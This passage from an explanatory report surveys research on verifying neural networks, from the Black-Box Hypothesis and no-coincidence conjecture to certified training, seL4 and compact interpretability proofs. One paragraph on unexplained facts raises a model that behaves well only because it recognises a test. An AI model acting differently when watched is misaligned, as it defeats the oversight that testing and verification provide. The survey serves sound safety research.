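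Reading the code of these circuits therefore reveals something that running them does not, even though their size is fixed. If factoring certain large numbers is hard, reading the code also reveals more than running it for some circuits with a constant number of layers of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least t of its inputs are 1. Two ReLU units can compute it as max(0, s − t + 1) − max(0, s − t), where s is the number of inputs that are 1, so the result covers some shallow ReLU networks.

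This refutes a version of the Black-Box Hypothesis for promise problems, in which an algorithm has to be right only on circuits from a specified family. It doesn't refute the original, which requires a property defined for all circuits, because the algorithm that recovers the secret might give different answers for two circuits outside the family that compute the same function.

Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires only that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits was obfuscated, if the two are the same size and compute the same function. They saw very little hope of achieving it, but in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to do so under well-studied cryptographic assumptions. Impagliazzo and colleagues had asked whether such obfuscators could help prove or disprove the Black-Box Hypothesis.

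### What a counterexample would make possible

Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the Black-Box Hypothesis is false exactly when circuit satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a circuit accepts at least one input, has a reasonably fast algorithm. One direction follows from the argument about P and NP. They proved part of the other direction by showing how to turn certain counterexamples to the hypothesis into satisfiability algorithms.

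The proof uses sensitivity. A property is sensitive at a function f and an input x if changing f's output on x alone changes whether f has the property. For example, "accepts an odd number of inputs" is sensitive at every function and every input. "Accepts at least one input" is sensitive at every input for the function that is always 0, but at no input for a function that accepts two inputs.

Suppose a fast algorithm A can decide from a circuit's code whether the function the circuit computes has some property. Suppose also that a function f has a small circuit F, and that changing f's output at any one of many inputs changes whether f has the property. The following steps then use A to determine whether another circuit C accepts any input.

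1. Add random conditions to C, such as "an even number of these five input bits are 1". Each condition removes about half of the accepted inputs. Trying one condition, then two, and so on gives a list of n circuits. If C accepts something, then with probability at least ½ some circuit on the list accepts exactly one input. If C accepts nothing, neither does any circuit on the list.
2. Flip a random selection of the input bits before they enter each circuit, which moves any single accepted input to a random place.
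3. Combine each circuit with F by "exactly one of the two". If the circuit accepts nothing, the combination still computes f. If it accepts one input, the combination differs from f at that input only.
4. Run A on F and on each combination. If the answers ever differ, C accepts something.

If the property is sensitive at half of all inputs, one round detects a satisfiable C with probability at least ¼, and 20 rounds all miss it with probability below 1/300. Impagliazzo and colleagues showed that this covers every non-trivial counting property, because each is sensitive at half or more of the inputs for some function with a small circuit. When sensitive inputs make up a much smaller share, a technique for amplifying small success probabilities still gives an algorithm whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n. However, someone has to supply the circuit F for each input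 length, and the proof gives no method of finding it.

In 2017 such an algorithm seemed very unlikely, partly because it would have contradicted a version of the exponential-time hypothesis. OpenAI disproved that hypothesis in October 2026, as Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, but its 3-SAT algorithm isn't the kind that a strong counterexample to the Black-Box Hypothesis would provide. A circuit with n inputs and n² gates becomes a formula with about n² variables. The algorithm's exponent is then a multiple of n²·log log n/√(log n), which grows faster than n, the exponent for trying all 2ⁿ inputs. A strong counterexample would therefore still be surprising.

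In 2019, Hao Huang proved the sensitivity conjecture. His theorem implies that if a property defined on all functions takes exponentially many runs to decide, it is highly sensitive at some function. The argument above also requires that function to have a small circuit, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

### Simpler circuits and weaker analysts

The Black-Box Hypothesis is easier to settle for some restricted kinds of program. It can be disproved without unproved assumptions for read-once branching programs, which are flowcharts that test each input bit at most once on any path. Such a program accepts some input exactly when a path leads from the start to an accepting end. This is easy to check on the chart, but someone who can only run the program may need about 2ⁿ attempts for n input bits. The hypothesis is true for formulas that use only AND and OR and mention each variable once,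 because about n² well-chosen runs are enough to reconstruct the whole formula.

Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, restricted the analyst instead. They proved, for example, that polynomial-size circuits with a constant number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates can't decide any non-trivial input-output property from a circuit's code. The proof resembles Rice's. It starts with one circuit that has the property and one that lacks it. For any string y, one can build a third circuit that computes whether y contains an odd number of 1s, then behaves like the first circuit if it does and like the second if it doesn't. An analyst that could decide whether the third circuit has the property could therefore determine whether y has an odd number of 1s, which such circuits are known to be unable to do.

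Real analysts are far more powerful than that, since they can at least run the network they are reading. In 2021, Chapman and Williams called the hypothesis a major open problem for ordinary polynomial-time analysts. They did show that, for counting properties, reading the code gives polynomial-size circuits no advantage over running it if and only if no polynomial-size circuits solve circuit satisfiability.

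### The no-coincidence conjecture

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, are more hopeful. They expect that when a network does something that would be very unlikely by chance, its structure contains a reason. They took this idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has an explanation. For instance, if 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits of π instead of 10 per cent, there ought to be a reason, even if nobody could turn it into a proof.

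The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, whose gates never map two different inputs to the same output. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

A random circuit is very unlikely to have this property. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output ends in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024. So we would expect about 1,024 of these inputs to give outputs that also end in ten zeros, and if the outputs were independent, the chance of there being none would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits, such as the one that flips every bit, have the property for an obvious reason.

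The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier that takes a circuit and a string of advice and meets two conditions. For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, the verifier rejects whatever advice it is given.

If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false. From an ordinary circuit with input x, one can build a reversible circuit that takes x and two more strings, y and z, of the same length. It leaves all three unchanged if the ordinary circuit accepts x, and flips every bit of z otherwise. The reversible circuit has property P exactly when the ordinary circuit accepts no input. Short, reliable proofs of P would therefore give short proofs that ordinary circuits are unsatisfiable.

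The 99 per cent condition avoids this by allowing the verifier to make mistakes on unusual circuits. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ cases then matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating P, so about 37 per cent of such circuits satisfy P. A verifier that must accept all of these will probably accept the other 63 per cent too. Its approval would mean only that the circuit's structure makes P plausible, which is much less than a safety certificate provides.

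Even if the conjecture is true, good advice is only guaranteed to exist, and an analyst may have no way to find it. This is why obfuscation doesn't obviously refute the conjecture. If someone obfuscates a circuit that has the property, an analyst who sees only the result doesn't have the original circuit or the obfuscator's random choices. But the advice can contain both, and the verifier can check them by repeating the obfuscation.

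The Alignment Research Center says it may lose faith that networks are explainable and change its research direction if the conjecture is false. That might be an overreaction, depending on how the conjecture fails. A few strange circuits without short explanations could be enough to refute it, because the first condition covers every circuit with the property, including any that an adversary designed.

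### A version for wide random networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proposed testing the conjecture on neural networks with random weights. This requires a network's outputs on different inputs to be nearly independent, as they are for random reversible circuits. They showed that the outputs of very wide and deep networks are nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average over normally distributed inputs is zero.

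ReLU fails this test because its output is never negative and averages about 0.4. With the standard choice of random weights for ReLU networks, two inputs that start out uncorrelated have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two, and the correlation approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. Subtracting the average gives max(0, z) − 0.4, which passes the test, and a small correlation then shrinks by about a quarter in each layer. Tanh also passes because its positive and negative values cancel.

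Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture concerns tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and a number of layers proportional to log n. The property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. The rest of the conjecture follows the circuit version. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

As stated, however, the property isn't rare. Each output is all negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ and there are 2ⁿ inputs, so a random network has one violation on average. If the outputs behave independently, about 37 per cent of random networks have none, and a verifier that accepts all of these can't also reject 99 per cent of random networks. Checking only the first half of the output numbers would fix this, because the expected number of violations would then be 2 to the power n/2.

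A further difficulty is that the outputs of these networks are less independent than those of random circuits. The remaining dependence shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so matching the circuits' independence might require networks of exponential width.

### Matching random sampling

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) aims to estimate a network's average output, such as how often it does something catastrophic. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that reasoning from the weights can do at least as well with the same amount of computation.

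Reasoning about a network's structure could make it possible to estimate the probability of a rare failure with far fewer runs than random testing needs. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. A few million runs are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities, whereas finding one catastrophe by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

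The principle concerns networks with two inputs, a context c and a random input x, and the task is to estimate the average output over x for a given c. For every architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights an explanation at most proportional in length to the weights. The estimator receives the weights, the explanation, the context and a tolerance ε, and its running time must be at most on the order of 1/ε² forward passes. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, must be at most ε² times the average variance of the output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve. The context is included because without it the explanation could simply contain the answer.

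The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose the only structural information available is that the average output should be 0, and the estimator runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2ⁿ, because nothing known about the structure implies that the other inputs behave like those 100.

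The principle depends on this requirement, which has no formal definition. Anyone who has the weights can also run the network, so without the requirement, sampling itself would satisfy the principle. The Alignment Research Center hopes that a mechanistic method that matches sampling on every network will greatly outperform it on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit, but no theorem guarantees this.

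The principle is compatible with the Black-Box Hypothesis, which concerns exact answers from an algorithm that receives no explanation. One version of the principle extends beyond neural networks to any program that must stop within a million steps. An estimator for all such programs would also work for every network architecture.

An explanation is useful in practice only if someone can find it. A second version of the principle therefore assumes that an algorithm can build the explanation during the network's training, in about the same time as the training itself. This would roughly double the computation a developer needs. It would not help an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights. The estimator might also be unable to check the explanation, so its users would have to trust whoever produced it.

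### Results for random networks

A simple mechanistic method is to pass averages through a network or circuit step by step. It goes wrong when signals depend on each other. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are random bits, (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) is 1 with probability 1/8. The method treats the two brackets as independent, although both contain x₂, and so gives ¼ × ¼ = 1/16.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) corrects for such dependence by tracking cumulants. The first cumulants of a set of signals are their averages, the second are their variances and covariances, and higher ones measure how far the signals depart from a normal distribution. The method starts with the known cumulants of normally distributed inputs and approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, without ever running the network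 on an input.

For networks of width n with random weights and a fixed number of layers, the method provably needs about n times less computation than sampling for the same accuracy, if the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

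The advantage was largest for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 forward passes, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent. Sampling with the same amount of computation would usually find no examples. But these comparisons measure computation in arithmetic operations, and the current software spends most of its running time on steps that involve few of them.

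These results show that reading the weights can reveal more than running the network for the same effort, but random networks are a favourable case. When the weights are independent and random, the dependence between units is weak and follows a predictable pattern. Training can create much stronger dependence. Wu and colleagues expect that analysing trained networks, or networks chosen by an adversary, will require information about how the weights were chosen. They successfully used their method to train a small network, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stopped being random.

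### Very small trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The best-studied ones read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. They are iterated networks, in which the ReLU units' values at each step feed into the next.

A network with ten parameters can identify the position of the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. In a hand-built version, two units first store max(0, x₀) and max(0, −x₀). When x₁ arrives, they combine it with the stored values to get max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁). If the first is positive, x₀ is smaller, and if the second is positive, x₁ is. For the sequence 3, 1, the units end at 0 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position.

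The trained version works in nearly the same way, but its weights are slightly off. The researchers calculated from the weights that it should fail about once in 13,000 sequences, which is very close to the measured rate. The table shows how far they got with larger versions.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Estimate of the accuracy from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99 per cent | Much more efficient than sampling |
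| 32 | 3 | 98.5 per cent | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3 per cent | None that competes with sampling |

Researchers have measured understanding of a network in two ways. One compares the error of an estimate with the error of sampling that uses the same amount of computation. The other, surprise accounting, counts the bits of coincidence that remain unexplained, including those in the explanation itself. An explanation counts as full if this total is no larger than the bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

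For the ten-parameter network, the explanation relies on the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four, which take 14 bits. It also relies on four comparisons between coefficients, at one bit each, and two near-equalities that hold to one part in 2¹¹, at 11 bits each. The total is 40 bits, which the researchers think is plausibly about how much selection training had to apply. They checked almost every linear piece of the network separately, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, they reduced the work by using approximate symmetries, and they believe they more or less fully understand it.

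Researchers have worked out what several of the 16 units in the 432-parameter network do. One holds approximately the largest number seen up to the previous step. Others compute the largest number when one recent number is left out, which helps find the second largest. For example, leaving 9 out of 4, 9, 7 makes 7 the largest. A hand-built 22-unit network based on this idea gets 99 per cent of sequences right. But most of the trained network's remaining units are densely connected, and the errors in the approximate descriptions add up. The Alignment Research Center published the network as a challenge and would regard a method that matches sampling on such models as a major breakthrough.

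Martin Keane, a reader who took up the challenge, found a pattern in which units switch off. If the largest number comes before the second largest, the units that compare numbers switch off in a different pattern for each distance between the two. If the largest comes after, all of those units switch off. Once the pattern for every step is known, the whole run reduces to linear formulas. Estimating the network's accuracy would still require working out from the weights how often those formulas give the wrong answer.

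Running this network on 10,000 random sequences takes a computer a fraction of a second and measures its accuracy to within about half a percentage point. So in these tests, running the network was still the better way to measure the average behaviour of trained networks with more than a few dozen parameters. Verifiers can read much larger networks, but they check whether a property holds for every input in a small region rather than measuring average behaviour.

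### Facts that the weights don't contain

All these estimates assume that a formula, such as a normal distribution, describes the inputs. A language model's inputs come from human writing, and nobody has a formula for that. Wu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. A model that continues "Barack" with "Obama" is usually right because of a fact about the world, and nobody can derive that fact by reasoning about the model's weights. An explanation of the model's accuracy must therefore assume some facts about the data.

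If an explanation may include unexplained facts, one of them might be "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to". Such an explanation would also fit a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test. A possible solution is to prefer explanations whose unexplained facts are simple. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes very little information to state, while a full description of when a model behaves well may be about as complicated as the model itself. An explanation that derives the good behaviour from the model's internal workings should therefore be shorter than one that assumes it. Nobody has yet shown on a real model that this preference reliably separates the two kinds of fact.

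It is also hard to decide what a limited explanation should include. A large model has many small regularities, and a rare dangerous behaviour may barely affect its average performance. The matching sampling principle partly avoids this choice by requiring the explanation to record the structure that training produced, whatever question someone later asks. It lets the estimator use computation for details that have no structure. But someone still has to choose which facts about the outside world to record.

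A second network that generates realistic inputs from random numbers could replace the real data, giving every input a precise mathematical description. But the second network would have learned from real data, so its weights would now contain the unexplained facts. An agent that uses tools raises the same problem, because its success may depend on whether a calculator or a website gives correct answers. If the agent hands a task to another AI system, an explanation of the agent's weights can cover the decision to delegate, but the other system needs a separate explanation.

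## Whether trained networks resemble the hard cases

The hardness proofs use networks with hand-chosen weights, so they do not show whether training ever produces networks that are as hard to verify. One reason to doubt that it does is that the hand-built networks need weights that balance each other exactly, and trained weights rarely do.

### Adding noise to the hard cases

Soltanalian's theorem shows that upsetting this balance with random noise doesn't make every hard network easy. If a verifier that is always right took expected polynomial time on the noisy version of every network, NP would be contained in BPP. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every instance. Repeating such an algorithm and taking the majority answer makes errors as rare as one likes, so a 3-SAT algorithm of this kind, which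 most theorists think doesn't exist, would be nearly as useful as a proof that P = NP.

The proof uses a network with four ReLU units for each clause of a formula. Let l₁, l₂ and l₃ be the values of the clause's three terms, where the value of "NOT a" is 1 − a. The clause contributes

⅔·[max(0, l₁ − ½) + max(0, l₂ − ½) + max(0, l₃ − ½)] − max(0, (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ − 1)/3).

This is 0 if no term is true. It is ⅓ − 0 if one is true, ⅔ − ⅓ if two are true, and 1 − ⅔ if all three are true, so every true clause adds exactly ⅓. As in the 3-SAT network described earlier, fractional inputs never give a higher value than the best assignment of 0s and 1s.

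Suppose a formula has 600 clauses, and either all can be true together or every assignment makes at least 60 of them false. In the first case the network's largest output is 200, and in the second it is at most 180. If the safety limit is 190, the true maximum is at least 10 away from it in both cases. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0005 and affects up to 8,404 weights and biases. Soltanalian worked out how far each one can move the output. Even if all the shifts push in the same direction, they total at most about 5.4 on average. With 6,000 clauses, the margin is 100 and the total shift averages at most 54. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the average shift stays below the margin, and the random variation around it shrinks relative to the margin.

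A randomised algorithm can use a fast verifier to solve such a formula. It builds the network, adds the noise itself and runs the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time. The probability that the verifier needs longer than that is at most 1 in 100.

Other hard cases are fragile. An unsatisfiable formula may have an assignment that makes only one clause false, in which case the margin is 1/6 regardless of the formula's size. Soltanalian compared growing and fixed margins in networks made of up to 128 copies of a small block. When the margin grew with the number of blocks, the noise level at which his bound protected the answer half the time stayed at about 0.0011. With a fixed margin, that level fell from 0.0012 for one block to 0.0000085 for 128.

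Soltanalian makes no such claim about typical trained networks. His theorem starts from worst-case networks and adds noise that is small compared with weights of up to 1. It does not rule out fast methods for networks with few inputs, networks in which few units can switch, or networks whose outputs training has pushed well away from the limit.

### How many linear regions a trained network has

A linear region is a set of inputs that share an activation pattern. A network with few regions is easy to verify. The verifier starts from any allowed input, checks that input's region with a linear program, crosses the region's boundaries into its neighbours, and repeats until it finds no new regions. The running time depends on how many regions exist, which may be far fewer than the 2ᵏ patterns that k units allow.

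Qi, Wei and colleagues proved in *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) that a ReLU network can divide a straight line through its input space into at most as many linear pieces as the product of its layer widths, each increased by one. For six layers of 50 units, the limit is 51⁶, or about 18 billion pieces. Typical networks produce far fewer. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) that, before training, the average number of pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units, which is 300 in this example. They then found in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) that the number of linear regions stays far below the maximum throughout training, even on tasks where more regions would help.

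These findings are encouraging for networks with few inputs, but much less so for image classifiers, which have many. A line has only one dimension, and the number of regions can grow very quickly with each added dimension, as the earlier count for networks with one hidden layer showed.

A network can also have few regions, and so be easier to analyse, because it has learned less. Qi and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce random labels and counted every region within a fixed area. When they made the task harder by adding points, the trained networks had markedly fewer regions, although their architecture allowed just as many. In the hardest cases, the drop often came with a failure to separate the two classes at all.

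Region counts can also exaggerate how complicated a network is, because neighbouring regions often have almost the same formula. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) uses this to simplify networks after training. Their method adjusts the bias of each unit that is almost always off until it is always off, then removes the unit. It also merges units that switch on and off together, and makes units that are almost always on fully linear. They tested it on the design of a chemical plant, with three networks standing in for parts of the process. The solver took 40 to 50 per cent less time and found solutions within 1 per cent of the reference. A guarantee for the simplified network doesn't automatically hold for the original, but an engineer can deploy the simplified one instead.

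Training choices also affect how hard a network is to analyse. Plate and colleagues report that penalising large weights can leave more units permanently on or off, which makes the network easier for a solver. Dropout, which switches off random units during training so that other units learn to compensate, can make it harder.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Certified training makes verifiability part of the goal. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training examples. Adversarial training first searches for a small change to each example that makes the network do badly, then trains on the changed example. This protects against the attacks the search finds, but the search may miss others. Certified training computes bounds on the network's outputs across all permitted changes, and adjusts the weights to improve the worst outcome those bounds allow.

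The best methods use interval bounds, the loosest kind, because tighter bounds make the training objective harder to optimise. Interval training also changes the weights so that the interval bounds become tighter. But it also restricts the network a great deal, so recent methods combine it with adversarial training.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared the two approaches using pairs of networks with the same seven-layer architecture. They trained a "teacher" adversarially, then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher's answers while keeping the student's own interval bounds tight. The table's last column gives the share of images that the student classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the answer.

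| Images | Largest change per pixel value | Teacher's ordinary accuracy | Student's ordinary accuracy | Student's accuracy under attack | Student's proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 of the range | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 0.3 of the range | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
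| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

α,β-CROWN couldn't verify any of the first ten images for any row's teacher, even with 1,000 seconds for each image. Yet the CIFAR-10 teacher trained for changes of 2/255 withstood a strong attack on 72 per cent of images, more than its student did. It may well be robust on most of those images, but this hasn't been proved. Ten images are a small sample, and a verifier that could handle a quarter of all images would still fail on all ten about 6 per cent of the time. Even so, the gap between 0 out of 10 and 65 per cent is too large to be chance. The teacher and student have the same size and architecture, so the difference must come from their trained weights.

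Making networks verifiable barely reduces ordinary accuracy on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 it reduces it by 9 percentage points with the smaller changes and 20 points with the larger ones. The full loss is probably greater, because the teacher networks had already lost some accuracy when they were made resistant to attacks.

Progress has also been slower than the literature suggests. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned several methods equally carefully and compared them over the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and proved accuracy. Older methods did much better than earlier papers had reported. For changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the newest methods were barely ahead of plain interval training, which dates from about 2018. Researchers also commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and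 colleagues tuned on separate images, the results were always worse, so published accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

Certified training therefore helps engineers who can choose how to train a network and can accept lower accuracy, but it does little for an auditor who receives a finished network. It also targets one property, that small changes to an image shouldn't change its label, and a different property would need its own training objective.

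### What made proofs about software possible

Rice's theorem rules out a single method for verifying all general-purpose programs, but people have proved some large programs correct. The best-known examples are seL4 and CompCert. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its C code does only what its specification allows. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the computer-checked proof has about 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, including 9 spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

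CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues proved that the translated program behaves only in ways that the original allows. By 2009 the compiler and its proof came to about 42,000 lines, three quarters of them proof, and had taken about three person-years. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested a range of compilers with millions of random programs. They found serious errors in every compiler, but CompCert's were all in parts that the proof didn't cover.

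These projects succeeded partly because they had a written specification. seL4's specification describes what each call to the kernel should do, but not how. CompCert's consists of mathematical definitions of C and of the processor's instructions. Both teams could therefore state exactly what they wanted to prove before they started.

The CompCert and seL4 teams could also divide the proof into parts. CompCert translates a program in more than a dozen passes, each with its own proof that it preserves the program's meaning. Together these proofs cover the whole compiler, and someone who changes one pass has to redo only that pass's proof. The seL4 team put an intermediate description between the specification and the C code, and proved each of the two steps separately.

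Finally, both teams wrote their code so that they could prove things about it. The seL4 programmers avoided features of C that are hard to reason about, such as pointers to local variables, and minimised interruptions to the kernel's work. The CompCert team sometimes left a difficult algorithm unproved and checked its output instead. For example, an unproved program decides which values to keep in the processor's fastest memory, and a small proved program checks the result. If the check fails, compilation stops.

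A trained network is simpler than a C program in some respects, since it has no pointers, interrupts or unbounded loops. But it usually has no complete specification. Nobody has written down what conditions each layer's output must meet, and the units are too densely connected for an analyst to study them one at a time. Certified training is the nearest equivalent to designing code to be verified, but so far it covers only a few narrow properties.

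A deeper difference is that seL4's developers knew why their code was supposed to work, and the proof spelled out their reasons in full. Nobody has such reasons for a trained network, because training selects weights by their results. An analyst must first discover how the network works, if there is an explanation short enough to find.

### The specification problem

Developers often use a network because they cannot write a specification. They train networks to recognise cats, for example, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a cat. Robustness avoids this problem by taking an image that a person has labelled and requiring nearby images to get the same label. If the person's label is wrong, a successful proof shows that the network makes the same mistake on all the nearby images.

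Some tasks suited to a network can still be specified. "The aircraft must never come within 150 metres of another" is easy to write down, even if nobody knows how to write a good controller by hand. Checking an answer can also be far easier than finding one. A network that proposes timetables or proofs doesn't have to be verified itself if a program proved correct checks each proposal. CompCert checks the output of its unproved algorithm in this way. Such checking doesn't work for a general-purpose chatbot, since no one can write a program that recognises every harmful answer.

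Even with a good specification, a proof depends on assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the processor and a small amount of hand-written machine code worked correctly. A proof about a driving network would need assumptions about how cameras turn streets into pixels, which is much harder to state precisely than how a processor adds two numbers.

### Whether AI makes proofs cheaper

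The effort of proving programs correct is another obstacle, but language models have started to reduce it. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write a program for each and prove that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically, 44 per cent in a version of Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. On an older test, in which models are given a Dafny program and only have to fill in the missing parts of its proof, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. Most of these tasks were far smaller than verifying an operating system kernel, but the models in use in late 2026 are much stronger.

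AI has begun to help analyse networks as well. The verifier Vibecheck was built with a coding agent, and Soltanalian used language models extensively to work out his proof. These cases show that AI can speed up building verifiers and developing theory, but it is less clear that AI can make particular networks much easier to verify.

AI can save labour in software verification by writing proofs that are long but still manageable. A computer can check the 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof in hours, and the expensive part was the human labour of writing them. But if the shortest proof that a network is safe has 10³⁰ steps, AI can't write it either. Some safe networks probably have no proof of manageable length, as explained earlier, and nobody knows whether large trained networks are among them. AI can also draft a specification of what a chatbot ought to do, but people have to decide whether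 it matches what they want.

If a good explanation of how a network works makes the proof shorter, AI could help more by finding that explanation. Researchers have tested whether explanations shorten proofs, using networks small enough to check by running every input.

### Proofs that use the mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right for 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible sequences. The researchers then worked out how the models found the largest number and devised 102 ways to prove a lower limit on their accuracy.

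Each model has one attention step, which gives larger numbers more weight and copies the numbers it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 60, 57, 3, the 60 gets about 40 times as much weight as the 57 and about 98 per cent of the total, so the model outputs 60.

The simplest proof uses none of this and runs the model on every sequence. A shorter one uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If the model is right whenever a sequence contains only its largest number, its last number and copies of one other number, it is also right when the other numbers differ from one another, so the proof has to check only three numbers at a time. Still shorter proofs can check two at a time because the attention weight on a number hardly depends on the last number in the sequence.

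| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷, about 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Three numbers at a time | 2²⁵, about 30 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, with cruder sums | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

Understanding the mechanism made the proof up to 67 million times shorter, but the shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. They replace parts of the model with simpler approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out.

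The proofs in the last two rows differ in how they add up the effects of different parts. Suppose one part contributes −y and another contributes y, where y is between 0 and 63. The sum is always 0. A proof that finds the minimum of each part separately gets −63 + 0 = −63, because it lets y be 63 in one part and 0 in the other. Moving the second part's average effect into the first before taking the minimum avoids most of this error. In the experiment, this doubled the accuracy the proof could guarantee and took about the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same kind gave better guarantees for models that followed the simple mechanism more closely.

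The main obstacle was that small errors add up. The matrix that sets the attention weights has one dominant pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, so replacing the matrix with that pattern alone changes little. But the matrix is a product of several others, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each of those separately, the worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. The errors mostly cancel in the model itself, but there may be no short explanation of why. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of what typically happens.

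### Larger and more complicated networks

The transformers in this experiment had no ReLU units, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to networks with one layer of them. The networks learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects, such as "swap the first two" and "reverse the order", into the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. Two earlier papers had explained such networks in different ways, but neither explanation led to a useful guarantee. A new explanation, based on the symmetries of the task, gave a proof three times faster than running all 14,400 pairs. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, so proofs can help to decide between plausible explanations. For the other networks, the new explanation left out too much to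 give this guarantee.

ReLU layers can be hard to explain even when the task is simple. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), earlier work on networks that perform modular addition had explained everything except the ReLU layer. One attempt described that layer by listing its output for every input, which is accurate but takes as much computation as running the network on every input.

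In all these cases, people worked out the explanation and the proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs automatically with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of recognisable features. The proof bounds the error of this description one layer at a time. Each layer can increase the error from the layer before and adds some of its own. If every layer can triple an error and adds 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 295.

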